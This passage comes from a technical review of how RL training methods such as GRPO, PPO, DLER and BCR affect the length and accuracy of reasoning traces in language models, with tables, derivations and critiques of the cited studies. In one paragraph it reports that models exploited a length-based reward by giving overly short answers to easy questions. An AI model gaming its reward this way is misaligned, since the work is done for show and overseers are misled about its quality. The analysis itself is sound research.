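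During training, responses kept getting shorter while accuracy fluctuated and then declined. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cap was penalising good reasoning. To estimate how often this could happen, they took responses of up to 8,000 tokens from the starting model, cut them at 4,000 and checked the answers again. About 29% of the responses that had been correct now failed, and most of these had lost only the final answer or the closing steps. In training, every token in such a response gets a negative advantage if any other response in its group succeeds.

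The proposed remedy keeps the token limit but changes which steps the update affects. It splits each response at blank lines and measures the model's confidence in a step by the average log-probability of its tokens. It then sets the advantage to zero for the least confident 30% of steps in correct rollouts and the most confident 30% in failed ones. Average length fell further, to 3,407 tokens, and accuracy reached 54.5%. These results fit the diagnosis, but the method changes the treatment of correct and failed rollouts together, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from protecting truncated work.

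Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) disagree with Yang and colleagues about terminology and, in *DLER*, call truncation "the simplest length penalty". When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using ordinary GRPO with truncation, its responses became shorter but its accuracy steadily fell. At the start of training, nearly half of the prompts gave no signal because all 16 rollouts scored zero, mostly for exceeding the token limit.

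Liu, Dong and colleagues also blame the way GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 correct solutions finish and the last exceeds the token limit, the overlong one gets an advantage of about −3.9, the largest penalty possible in a group of that size. With one divisor for the whole batch, accuracy recovered after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points higher than with GRPO, at a similar length. The full DLER recipe also loosens a limit on how fast improbable tokens can gain probability and discards prompts on which all rollouts earn the same reward. They report that the recipe cuts length by more than 70% with no loss of accuracy.

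With the full recipe, responses first became much shorter, then grew until they used most of the 4,000-token limit. Without the filter for tied prompts, they stayed at about 2,000 tokens. The regrowth supports Yang and colleagues' claim that tokens within the limit carry no penalty, since a penalty on every token would have kept discouraging longer responses. A researcher who stopped the run early would have reported only the shortening.

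For *JustRL* the cause is less certain. Under a 16,000-token limit, its responses averaged about 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at first and settled at 4,000 to 5,000 by step 1,000. The paper describes this as natural compression. The limit must have mattered on hard problems, because the starting model averaged nearly 16,000 tokens on AIME 2024 in the tests by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. But wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a reward for accuracy might have shortened the responses even without a limit. *JustRL* reports no run with a different limit that could separate the two explanations.

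In the April BCR paper, Yang and colleagues say that BCR's savings can't come from "residual length supervision" in the starting model, JustRL, because it was trained with a pure accuracy reward. But that 1.5B model had already trained for 4,380 steps under a token cap, which also puts pressure on length. They measure the savings against JustRL's own lengths, so shortening from the earlier training doesn't inflate the figures. However, their results don't show how a model with no history of length pressure would respond to BCR.

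A token limit doesn't always shorten output much. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* found that a small sampling budget barely shortened the output of DeepScaleR-1.5B, whereas Wang and colleagues shortened the same model's output by 26%. Both results could be right if one experiment had fewer rollouts that hit the limit, or a shorter training run.

### Why some explicit penalties collapse

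Yang and colleagues argue that a cap is also safer than an explicit penalty. They added a penalty to BCR's reward equal to the response length divided by the maximum length, with a weight of 1, and applied it to both right and wrong responses. They tried accuracy weights of 2 and 5, and in both runs the model's responses kept getting shorter until its accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform soft penalties".

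The size of the penalty explains much of this. If the maximum length is the 5,120-token cap, some invented responses to three problems would score as follows:

| Response | No penalty | Penalty, accuracy weight 2 | Penalty, accuracy weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong guesses in 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hits the cap with one correct answer | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Finishes in 4,500 tokens, one correct | 1.67 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
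| Finishes in 4,500 tokens, two correct | 2.33 | 1.45 | 3.45 |

With an accuracy weight of 2, three instant guesses score higher than 4,500 tokens of reasoning that gets one problem right. The format point favours guessing further, because a correctly formatted guess earns it with almost no tokens. With a weight of 5, working through the problems scores higher than guessing if the model finishes, so the weights don't fully explain that collapse. But many responses would have hit the cap early in training, and one correct answer followed by truncation still scores lower than three guesses.

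Groups in which every answer is wrong may account for the rest. Four wrong responses of 4,000, 4,100, 4,200 and 4,300 tokens, all in the required format, would have rewards that differ only through the penalty, by about 0.02 from one to the next. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are as large as the usual difference between right and wrong answers, but they only train the model to give shorter wrong answers. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller would hardly change them, because the weight almost cancels in the division. This could be why Lee and colleagues saw a collapse with a weight of only 0.01 on the length of wrong answers. The advantage formula in the April BCR paper omits the division, so it is unclear how far this applies to the paper's two runs.

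Data from Liu, Zhou and colleagues fit the same explanation. They tested Efficient Reasoning, an earlier method that penalises a correct response for being long compared with the others in its group. Reducing the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.05 raised the average length only from 2,629 to 2,798 tokens. The method did not apply the length penalty to wrong answers, but accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 83.9% to between 74.4% and 78.1%. The researchers found that models exploited the reward by giving overly short answers to easy questions.

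LASER, by contrast, trained well even though its reward explicitly depends on length. With a target of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 2,895 tokens and 57.1% accuracy, compared with 2,915 tokens and 55.3% for the plain 8,192-token cap. With a target of 8,192, it averaged 4,509 tokens and 60.2% accuracy, above the starting model's 56.9%. An explicit length reward can therefore produce responses about as short as a cap does, with higher accuracy, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' general conclusion from their two failed runs.

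The methods differ in whether they stop favouring shorter answers at some point, and this seems to matter. LASER gives the same bonus to any correct answer within the target, and a cap likewise treats all finished answers alike. The penalty in the BCR comparison favours shorter responses until the response is empty, and a penalty based on comparisons within a group always favours the shortest correct answer. Yang and colleagues say that they appended the penalty to their reward, which suggests that the shared cap stayed in place and the BCR comparison is between a cap alone and a cap plus a penalty. Their figure caption also describes "rapidly negative accuracy rewards", which is puzzling because the accuracy reward they define can't fall below zero.

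*JustRL* reports a milder failure, from a penalty that applied only to the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. Most responses would have escaped it once the average length fell to 5,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty. The entropy of the model's output, which measures how varied its next-token choices are, settled at 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 1.2 to 1.4. *JustRL* infers that the penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored enough. But it also notes that the same penalty works in DAPO, the training recipe it came from, and doesn't claim that penalties are harmful in general.

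Liu, Dong and colleagues applied the DLER recipe to several kinds of length penalty. They report that the more elaborate penalties no longer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than truncation did, only finer control over where on that trade-off a model ends up. If that holds for other models, the optimiser caused many of the failures that researchers have blamed on length penalties.

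## How the optimiser and the choice of problems move length

Training can change response length even if no rollout reaches the length cap. The algorithm weights long and short responses differently, and the effect on length depends on how often the model succeeds, which depends on how hard the training problems are. Responses can therefore become shorter or longer without the model adapting to a limited token budget.

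### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but it averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Without the clipping that limits the size of an update, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|o_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_j|}\rho_{j,t}\,A_j ,$$

where $|o_j|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $j$. The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. It starts at 1, so each token enters the update with weight $A_j/|o_j|$, apart from the common factor $1/S$.

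If half of the rollouts in a group are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. Each token in a correct answer then has a weight of +0.001 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and +0.00025 if it is 4,000. For wrong answers of the same lengths, the weights are −0.001 and −0.00025. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, because a long wrong answer is penalised less per token.

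These tendencies have opposite effects, and according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) they roughly balance in GRPO. The arithmetic supports this, since GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, even when successes are rare. With 4 right answers out of 16, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, for totals of about +6.9 and −6.9. If right and wrong answers have the same spread of lengths, dividing by length has no net effect.

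When response lengths differ, dividing by length can reverse the direction of the update. In the earlier example of four rollouts, with correct solutions of 2,000 and 9,000 tokens and wrong ones of 3,000 and 6,000, the update slightly favoured longer responses, but that calculation left out the length divisor. Including it gives the 2,000-token solution the largest weight per token, and by a rough calculation the update then favours shorter responses.

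To test the effect, Liu, Chen and colleagues modified GRPO to divide by a constant instead of the response length, and dropped its division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They call the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on questions from the MATH dataset with an accuracy-only reward. Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference. GRPO's weighting therefore seems to cause only some of the growth. Because the experiment removed both divisors at once, it can't show how much comes from dividing by response length alone.

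Liu, Chen and colleagues found GRPO's length divisor in all five open-source PPO implementations they list, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. Experiments reported as using PPO may therefore have the same bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler training method and found that training on both right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

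Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, left the divisor out for the opposite reason, to encourage longer reasoning. They were training a base model with a trillion parameters, and base models tend to write short responses. The reasoning became excessively long and repetitive, so in a later stage they put the divisor back to keep the length under control.

Both choices could make sense if the long responses were mostly wrong in one experiment and mostly right in the other, but neither paper establishes this. Without the divisor, a long correct answer has as much weight per token as a short one, and so more in total. Between the stages, Tang and colleagues also retrained the base model on shortened versions of its shortest correct solutions and removed a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

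Their comparison of four algorithms is better evidence that the optimiser affects length. They ran it on a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, and kept the data and learning rate the same. Responses lengthened faster under DAPO and CISPO, two variants that strengthen the signal from improbable tokens, than under GRPO. GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens, produced little growth. The format reward also affected length. One version led to uncontrolled growth with no gain in reward, while another got the model to stop properly. A developer could therefore get very different lengths without changing the accuracy reward.

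### When most attempts fail

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, propose more generally that training lengthens responses when rewards are mostly negative and shortens them when rewards are mostly positive. Their main argument concerns PPO, whose critic predicts the final reward while the response is being generated. Let $R$ be the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction. PPO passes $R$ back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by $\lambda$, often 0.95, at each step. The last token receives $R$, the one before it $0.95R$, and so on.

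In a long response these shares add up to $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, however long the response is. Averaging over its $T$ tokens, and reversing the sign because the algorithm minimises a loss, gives

$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} ,$$

plus an error from changes in the critic's predictions along the way. A wrong answer with $R=-0.5$ then has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 at 4,000. For a right answer with $R=+0.5$, the losses are −0.01 and −0.0025. The lower loss belongs to the longer of the wrong answers and the shorter of the right ones. If $\lambda$ is 1, length drops out of the main term, and the possible error grows with length instead.

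The proof guarantees the direction only if the critic's prediction changes by less than $|R|/T$ from one token to the next, which is 0.000125 for the 4,000-token answers above. The optimiser also changes only the probabilities of tokens, so it can't directly set a length that lowers the loss. A more direct explanation might be that the last token, which ends the response, receives the whole surprise, while a token 90 steps earlier receives about 1% of it. After a wrong answer, the update would then mostly make the model less likely to stop where it did.

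Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu, Chen and colleagues' explanation of how GRPO affects length, arguing that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. They propose instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the response less likely, and a positive advantage makes it more likely. But GRPO applies the same advantage to every other token in the response, including those that continued a wrong answer, so this doesn't settle whether responses get longer or shorter. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that when two correct answers have the same advantage, the shorter one generally gets the stronger push on its first token. That result depends on the division by length, so the two papers agree more than the dispute suggests.

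To demonstrate the lengthening, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. However, the loss is averaged over the response, so it would probably fall with length whatever caused the growth.

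The evidence for shortening is better. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, with initial solve rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. The researchers proposed training in two phases, first on hard problems to build ability, then on problems the model occasionally solves to make its reasoning concise. They treated existing reasoning models as having completed the first phase and trained them with PPO on only eight MATH problems. MMLU-STEM, in the last row of the results, is a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions.

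| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the 1.5B model and 40% for the 7B model. Accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models, although the paper describes it as preserved. Overall average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM. The paper also reports checkpoints selected for short responses with reasonable accuracy, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefits a little.

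The experiment tests the second phase but not the full two-phase recipe, and its result can be explained without the PPO theorem. Before training, the 1.5B model's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. If wrong answers are also longer across repeated attempts at the same problem, any algorithm that reinforces right answers will tend to shorten the model's responses. The averages can't establish that same-problem difference, because wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, which take more tokens anyway.

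### Keeping easier problems in the data

Developers often remove easy problems from the training data, because when every rollout in a group is right, all the advantages are zero. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that this practice makes models verbose, because the remaining problems need long solutions and the model comes to associate long responses with reward. They instead keep moderately easy problems and give them a larger share of the data.

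They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the same 4B model that Yang and colleagues used for BCR, with ordinary GRPO on one problem at a time. They removed problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts but kept those that it never solved. After 1,050 steps on this mixture, a second stage of 255 steps used about 14,500 harder problems. Each cell below gives accuracy and then average tokens, with a test limit of about 42,000 tokens:

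| Benchmark | Before training | After the easier mixture | After the harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 21,090 | 60.0%, 10,604 | 70.0%, 9,368 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.2%, 8,882 | 63.6%, 6,926 | 70.2%, 6,290 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6%, 5,466 | 95.0%, 3,575 | 95.2%, 3,162 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6%, 29,642 | 35.8%, 12,380 | 47.4%, 11,612 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1%, 1,792 | 89.2%, 2,124 | 89.0%, 1,893 |

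On AIME 2025, the final model solved 21 problems, compared with 22 at baseline, and used 56% fewer tokens. "Baseline accuracy" describes that result fairly, but after the stage with the easier mixture the model had solved only 18. Average accuracy over six benchmarks, including a test of instruction following, rose from 61.7% to 68.6%. The whole gain comes from Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems, and without it the average falls from 73.1% to 72.8%. The starting model's 4.6% on that set is suspiciously low, because SmolLM3, a smaller model that did worse on every other mathematics benchmark, scored 35.3%. Unfinished answers may have held the starting model back more than lack of ability.

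The shortening is large, but the experiment doesn't show that easy problems caused it. Training capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and at the start more than 15% of them hit the cap. Bounhar and colleagues include the limited space in their explanation, and they report no comparison run without the easy problems. The second stage fits their account poorly, because the problems were harder and the cap was the same, yet average length fell further on all six benchmarks. If the easier mixture had been holding length down, length would more likely have grown in this stage, although 255 steps may have been too few for growth to appear.

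Easy problems could still help if the model occasionally fails them, because GRPO heavily penalises a lone overlong failure. GRPO also increases these problems' total influence by dividing by the standard deviation. Measured by the sum of positive advantages in each group, a problem with 15 successes has 48% of the weight of one with 8 successes, compared with 23% without this division. This influence disappears once the model solves the problem every time.

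Bounhar and colleagues offer a further reason why hard problems might lengthen responses. On average, each additional token can only reduce uncertainty about the final answer, so a model could make its answer more predictable by writing more. This follows from the mathematics of entropy, but the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and a long response can settle firmly on a wrong one.

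They also interpret the results as adaptive allocation, since the model shortened its reasoning on hard problems but wrote slightly more on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems. This seems like weak evidence, because the extra tokens on GSM-Plus didn't improve accuracy, and a model that cut tokens where they didn't help would have cut them there too. However, the GSM-Plus responses were about 1,800 tokens long, so there may have been little to remove.

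As with *JustRL*, the reasoning became much shorter without a shared budget. BCR cut the same starting model's token use on AIME 2025 by only 16%, but its model was more accurate, at 83.3%. The two projects used different data, caps and test limits, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

### Growth on problems already solved

If easy problems really do hold length down, leaving them out should make responses grow. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, tested this with better controls. They define the length-scaling tax as the extra length that a model acquires on problems it could already solve. They choose a checkpoint $b$, collect the problems that it solves reliably, and keep this easy set fixed. If $L_b(k)$ is the average length of checkpoint $k$ on that set, the tax is

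$$\text{LST}_b(k)=\frac{L_b(k)-L_b^{\star}}{L_b^{\star}} ,$$

where $L_b^{\star}$ is the shortest average length at any checkpoint that meets the accuracy threshold. Fixing the set matters because an easy set chosen afresh at each checkpoint would gradually take in harder problems, which need longer answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for correct answers and a cap of 4,096 tokens, then sampled 32 responses to each test problem from AMC 2023, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. They built easy sets at five checkpoints, requiring a success rate of at least 87.5%. On all five sets, accuracy stayed roughly level while responses kept growing. They then varied the training problems and the cap. The ranges below cover the five easy sets, and the last column gives the improvement in accuracy on all the test problems:

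| Training problems and cap | Step | Length-scaling tax | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, 4,096 | 240 | 13.7–21.0% | 9.1 |
| All problems, 8,192 | 240 | 25.5–40.9% | 9.7 |
| All problems, 4,096 | 400 | 40.0–44.6% | 11.8 |
| All problems, 4,096 for 300 steps, then 8,192 | 400 | 33.7–42.2% | 12.6 |
| Hard problems only, 4,096 | 400 | 49.7–58.0% | 11.8 |

Training only on problems that the starting model solved in at most four of eight attempts increased the tax on every easy set by about 10 to 13 points, with no additional gain in accuracy. *Shorter but not Worse* lacked this comparison, though here the model's responses were growing. The result supports the idea that easier problems restrain length, but they didn't stop the growth, since even the full mixture produced a tax of at least 40% by step 400.

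A tax measured against the shortest checkpoint will usually be slightly positive by chance alone, because one checkpoint has to be the shortest. With 32 responses per problem, chance is unlikely to explain increases of 40% or more. But the sets are small, and the one from step 100 contains 26 problems, all from school competitions.

Wan and colleagues explain the growth by the lack of any signal from problems that the model always solves, which leaves nothing to preserve a short solution. Hard problems go on changing the model, and because the same parameters produce all of its answers, the changes reach the easy problems too. To first order, the change in the probability of a token $a$ at some point $s$ in an easy solution is

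$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\approx \eta\,\rho_{\mathcal H}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top} g_{\mathcal H} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho_{\mathcal H}$ the share of hard problems and $g_{\mathcal H}$ the average update that they produce. The formula explains how hard problems can alter easy solutions, but it doesn't say that the alteration must lengthen them. If training on the hard problems favoured shorter responses, the same spillover would shorten the easy ones. That could be part of the reason why the second stage in *Shorter but not Worse* reduced length on every benchmark.

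As a remedy, they kept the usual reward for unsolved problems but, on solved ones, trained the model to imitate a running average of its earlier versions. On reasoning problems answered in a single turn, this turned a tax of 19.0% into one of −3.7%. On tasks in which the model acts over several turns, the tax dropped to 13.7%, compared with 31.4% without the remedy. Accuracy was comparable or better. The result fits their explanation, but imitating an earlier, briefer model would probably limit length whatever had caused the growth.

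### Collapse to almost no reasoning

GRPO can also shorten responses until hardly any reasoning is left. Fatemi and colleagues used it to train the 1.5B model on four unsolvable olympiad problems, much as they had with PPO. Responses grew under PPO, but with GRPO the model quickly converged on outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, according to the paper's text. The figure caption refers to the minimum response length, so the typical response may not have shrunk as much.

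The two algorithms respond differently because GRPO, which has no critic, gets no signal from the reward when every rollout fails. That left the loss with only a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original version. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this penalty is smaller for short responses. That would be true if the penalty adds up over tokens. If the algorithm averages it over each response, as it does with the advantages, a shorter response wouldn't necessarily have a smaller penalty. The cause of the collapse is therefore uncertain, but it can't have been a preference for concise correct answers, because there were no correct answers to reinforce.

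Research on audio reasoning hints at another way reasoning length could collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. They point out that a model rewarded for its final answer can choose the right option without attending to the audio. They report that their own method settles at a stable reasoning length, avoiding both "degenerate collapse" and unbounded growth.

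If a model can choose an option equally well without written reasoning, the reasoning doesn't increase its reward. GRPO's weighting could then be enough to gradually remove the reasoning, since each token in a correct 50-token response has ten times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token one. This is a conjecture, and the stable length in the method of Yu and colleagues doesn't test it. They reward responses for meeting a list of quality criteria, which encourages longer reasoning, and subtract an explicit penalty for length, so the balance between those two terms determines where the length settles.

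### Which conditions separate the three outcomes

The experiments differ in too many ways to yield a single rule, but some of the conditions have much better support than others:

| Condition | Likely effect on length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO divides by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards | More growth, especially in wrong answers | Tested against a version without either divisor |
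| Training uses only hard problems, with the same cap | More growth on easy problems | Tested in one 4B base model |
| A reasoning model trains on a few problems that it sometimes solves | Shortening | Tested before and after training, with the mechanism inferred |
| The data include extra moderately easy problems | Shortening in a model that starts out verbose | Inferred, with no run that left them out |
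| The starting model writes long responses, and many are wrong or cut off | Shortening | Inferred by comparing studies |
| The starting model writes short responses and still has much to learn | Growth | Inferred by comparing studies |
| Every rollout fails under GRPO with a KL penalty | Collapse | Observed in one experiment, with the cause inferred |
| Written reasoning makes no difference to the answer | Collapse | Inferred |

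The starting model may explain more than any other entry. Training lengthened the responses of Qwen3-4B-Base and of the base models that Liu, Chen and colleagues and Tang and colleagues used. It shortened those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already wrote thousands of tokens. The distilled DeepSeek models, also verbose at the start, became briefer when they could solve at least some of the training problems, but the 1.5B model wrote even more under PPO when it could solve none. *JustRL* fits the pattern too, since it began with a distilled model. So does DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began with a base model and whose responses grew longer. However, the reasoning models were also more likely to hit the length cap, so their responses could have become shorter because of truncation rather than because they started out verbose.

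A direct test would be to train a verbose reasoning model with and without the easier problems, setting the length cap so high that no response reaches it. If its responses became shorter only when the easier problems were included, the choice of problems would be responsible. If they became shorter in both runs, the more likely cause would be that the model's right answers were already shorter than its wrong ones.

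## Fewer repeated checks and a more direct choice of method

A lower token count doesn't show what the model cut from its reasoning. It could save the same 3,000 tokens by repeating fewer checks, trying fewer methods or leaving out half of a proof, and a reward for the final answer would be the same in each case as long as the answer stayed right. In their April paper on BCR, Yang and colleagues print extracts from reasoning traces before and after training. They conclude that the model drops verbal habits and keeps every mathematical step.

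### What the shorter traces leave out

One problem from AIME 2025 asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. Both versions of the 1.5B model factorise the equation as $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)=0$. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, with (0, 0) in both sets, so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The starting model, JustRL, used 7,211 tokens. It repeatedly wrote "wait", returned to conditions it had already derived and recounted the solutions. Yang and colleagues estimate that this repetition took more than 3,500 tokens. After BCR training, the model reached the same answer in 3,639 tokens, so the missing checks account for almost all of the difference.

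In other traces, the trained model leaves out explanations. When asked for the number of digits in $8^5\cdot 5^{10}\cdot 15^5$, JustRL explained that raising a power to a power means multiplying the exponents, although it was already applying that rule correctly. The trained model rewrote the product as $243\times10^{15}$ and counted 18 digits. It used 1,425 tokens, compared with JustRL's 3,464.

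Yang and colleagues also describe a more direct choice of method. In their example, the task is to find the sum of all positive integers $n$ for which $n+2$ divides $3(n+3)(n^2+9)$. Substituting $n=-2$ gives a remainder of $3\cdot1\cdot13=39$, so $n+2$ must divide 39. That leaves $n=1$, 11 or 37, with a sum of 49. JustRL considered factorising and polynomial division before it found the remainder, and used 3,530 tokens, while the trained model substituted straight away and used 2,216.

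This example is less clear than the factorisation. Long division and substitution are two ways of computing the same remainder, so the trained model used a quicker calculation but not really a different idea. JustRL's detour also included the mistaken claim that the substitution should give zero. The result would have to be zero if $n+2$ divided the expression as a polynomial, but here $n+2$ only has to divide it for particular integers. The long division exposed the error, so some of the extra work was useful.

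### Sixteen chosen examples

The April paper contains 16 such comparisons, seven for the 1.5B model and nine for the 4B. Yang and colleagues say they picked the seven 1.5B comparisons for variety in topic, type of compression and outcome (either both models succeed or only the trained one does). The trained model is right in all 16 comparisons, while the starting model gives a wrong answer or none in seven of the 16.

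The 1.5B model's scores fell on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, so the starting model must have solved at least two problems on the first and 19 on the second that the trained model got wrong. Traces from those problems would be the most informative to print, since they might show that the trained model failed because it skipped a check or abandoned a method.

Yang and colleagues argue that the seven examples are representative because their average saving, 56.1%, falls within the 39.8–62.6% range they measured across the benchmarks. But the 56.1% is the mean of seven percentages, whereas the benchmark figures compare average token counts. Calculated the same way as the benchmark figures, the saving in the examples is 71% (from 9,716 tokens to 2,797), which is outside the range. Excluding one runaway response reduces the saving to 52%.

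The extracts are also very short. For the divisibility problem, the trained model's extract is perhaps 150 tokens of a 2,216-token trace, and the rest could contain checks, false starts or explanations of its own. Yang and colleagues read the full traces and report that the model executes each step once, but they don't count self-checks or changes of method across all the traces from either model. The examples make it plausible that BCR reduces repeated checking, but don't show by how much, or whether it reduces useless checks more than useful ones.

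### Missing steps in the shorter solutions

Yang and colleagues call the compression "syntactic, not semantic", meaning that the wording becomes shorter while the mathematical content stays the same or gets richer. The factorisation and digit-counting extracts fit this description, but a problem from BRUMO 2025 is harder to fit. The task is to find the smallest positive integer $n$ such that $z^n-1$ and $(z-\sqrt3)^n-1$ have a common root. JustRL never answered it, ending in repetitive output after more than 32,000 tokens, while the trained model gave the correct answer, 12, in 2,692 tokens.

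In its extract, the trained model first supposes that $z=e^{i\pi/6}$, then calculates that $z-\sqrt3=e^{5i\pi/6}$. Both numbers first return to 1 at the twelfth power, so it concludes that the smallest $n$ is 12. This proves that 12 works but doesn't rule out a smaller $n$, because a different $z$ might have allowed one.

The missing step takes only a few lines. A common root needs $z^n=1$ and $(z-\sqrt3)^n=1$, so both $z$ and $z-\sqrt3$ must have absolute value 1. Writing $z=x+iy$ gives

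$$x^2+y^2=1,\qquad (x-\sqrt3)^2+y^2=1 .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2\sqrt3\,x=3$, so $x=\sqrt3/2$ and $y=\pm1/2$. The only candidates are therefore $z=e^{\pm i\pi/6}$. Both have order 12, so $n$ must be a multiple of 12, and the smallest possible value is 12.

The full trace may well contain this argument, since the extract covers only a small part of it. But Yang and colleagues offer the extract as their evidence that compression loses no reasoning, and it contains a guess that happens to be correct instead of the decisive step.

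A second extract has a similar gap. The problem is to maximise the imaginary part of $z$ when $|1+z+z^2|=4$. The trained model sets $1+z+z^2=-4$, solves the quadratic and gets the correct maximum, $\sqrt{19}/2$. The extract doesn't explain why −4 is the best point on the circle. To justify it, let $u=(z+\tfrac12)^2$, so that the condition becomes $|u+\tfrac34|=4$ and

$$(\operatorname{Im} z)^2=\frac{|u|-\operatorname{Re}u}{2}.$$

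Neither $|u|$ nor $-\operatorname{Re}u$ can exceed 19/4, and both reach it at $u=-19/4$, where $1+z+z^2=-4$. The starting model used 10,122 tokens on this problem and got it wrong, so the trained model's short approach worked better in practice. It may still have been a good guess rather than a complete solution.

On one geometry problem, Yang and colleagues report that the trained 4B model combined recalled theorems with approximate estimation, then settled on three arc lengths and answered correctly. The method they describe falls short of a proof. The starting model had kept looking for a consistent set of arcs and never answered. By committing to an estimate, the trained model changed its reasoning as well as its wording.

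They also write that the trained model never omits a boundary check, yet in another example it drops a check that they call valid. JustRL found that a triangle with a 120° angle has sides 6, 10 and 14, then checked that these lengths can form a triangle. The check was redundant because the 120° angle means that $c^2=a^2+b^2+ab$, which makes $c$ less than $a+b$. It could only have caught an arithmetic error, and JustRL had made none.

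Several of the 4B examples contradict the "syntactic" description in a way that favours BCR. One concerns a party where every guest has exactly 12 enemies and any friend of an enemy is also an enemy. The starting model tested possible guest numbers individually and found two. The trained model noticed that the guests must split into equal groups of friends. With $k$ groups, the number of guests is

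$$n=12+\frac{12}{k-1},$$

which gives all six possible values. That is a different and better argument. So the mathematics does change between some of the traces, sometimes by gaining an idea and sometimes, at least in the extracts, by losing a justification.

### How often a check changes the answer

Whether the missing checks mattered depends on what such checks usually achieve. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every line that proposed an answer, then compared each proposed answer with the next. The answer stayed the same in more than 90% of these comparisons and usually changed from wrong to right in fewer than 2%. The text after the first proposed answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

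Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, found much the same in a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its first complete answer on MATH-500 matched its final one 95.78% of the time. The model also kept checking when it was wrong. Across six benchmarks, the text after the answer stopped changing made up 39.8% of the reasoning in correct responses and 42.5% in incorrect ones.

Even if each check rarely corrects a wrong answer, many checks together can correct a useful number. Kang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B by stopping its reasoning as soon as a small detector model spotted a proposed answer. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows the share of wrong answers under early stopping that full reasoning corrects, after subtracting any right answers that further reasoning makes wrong.

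| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Tokens saved | Errors avoided by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% | 17% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 14% |

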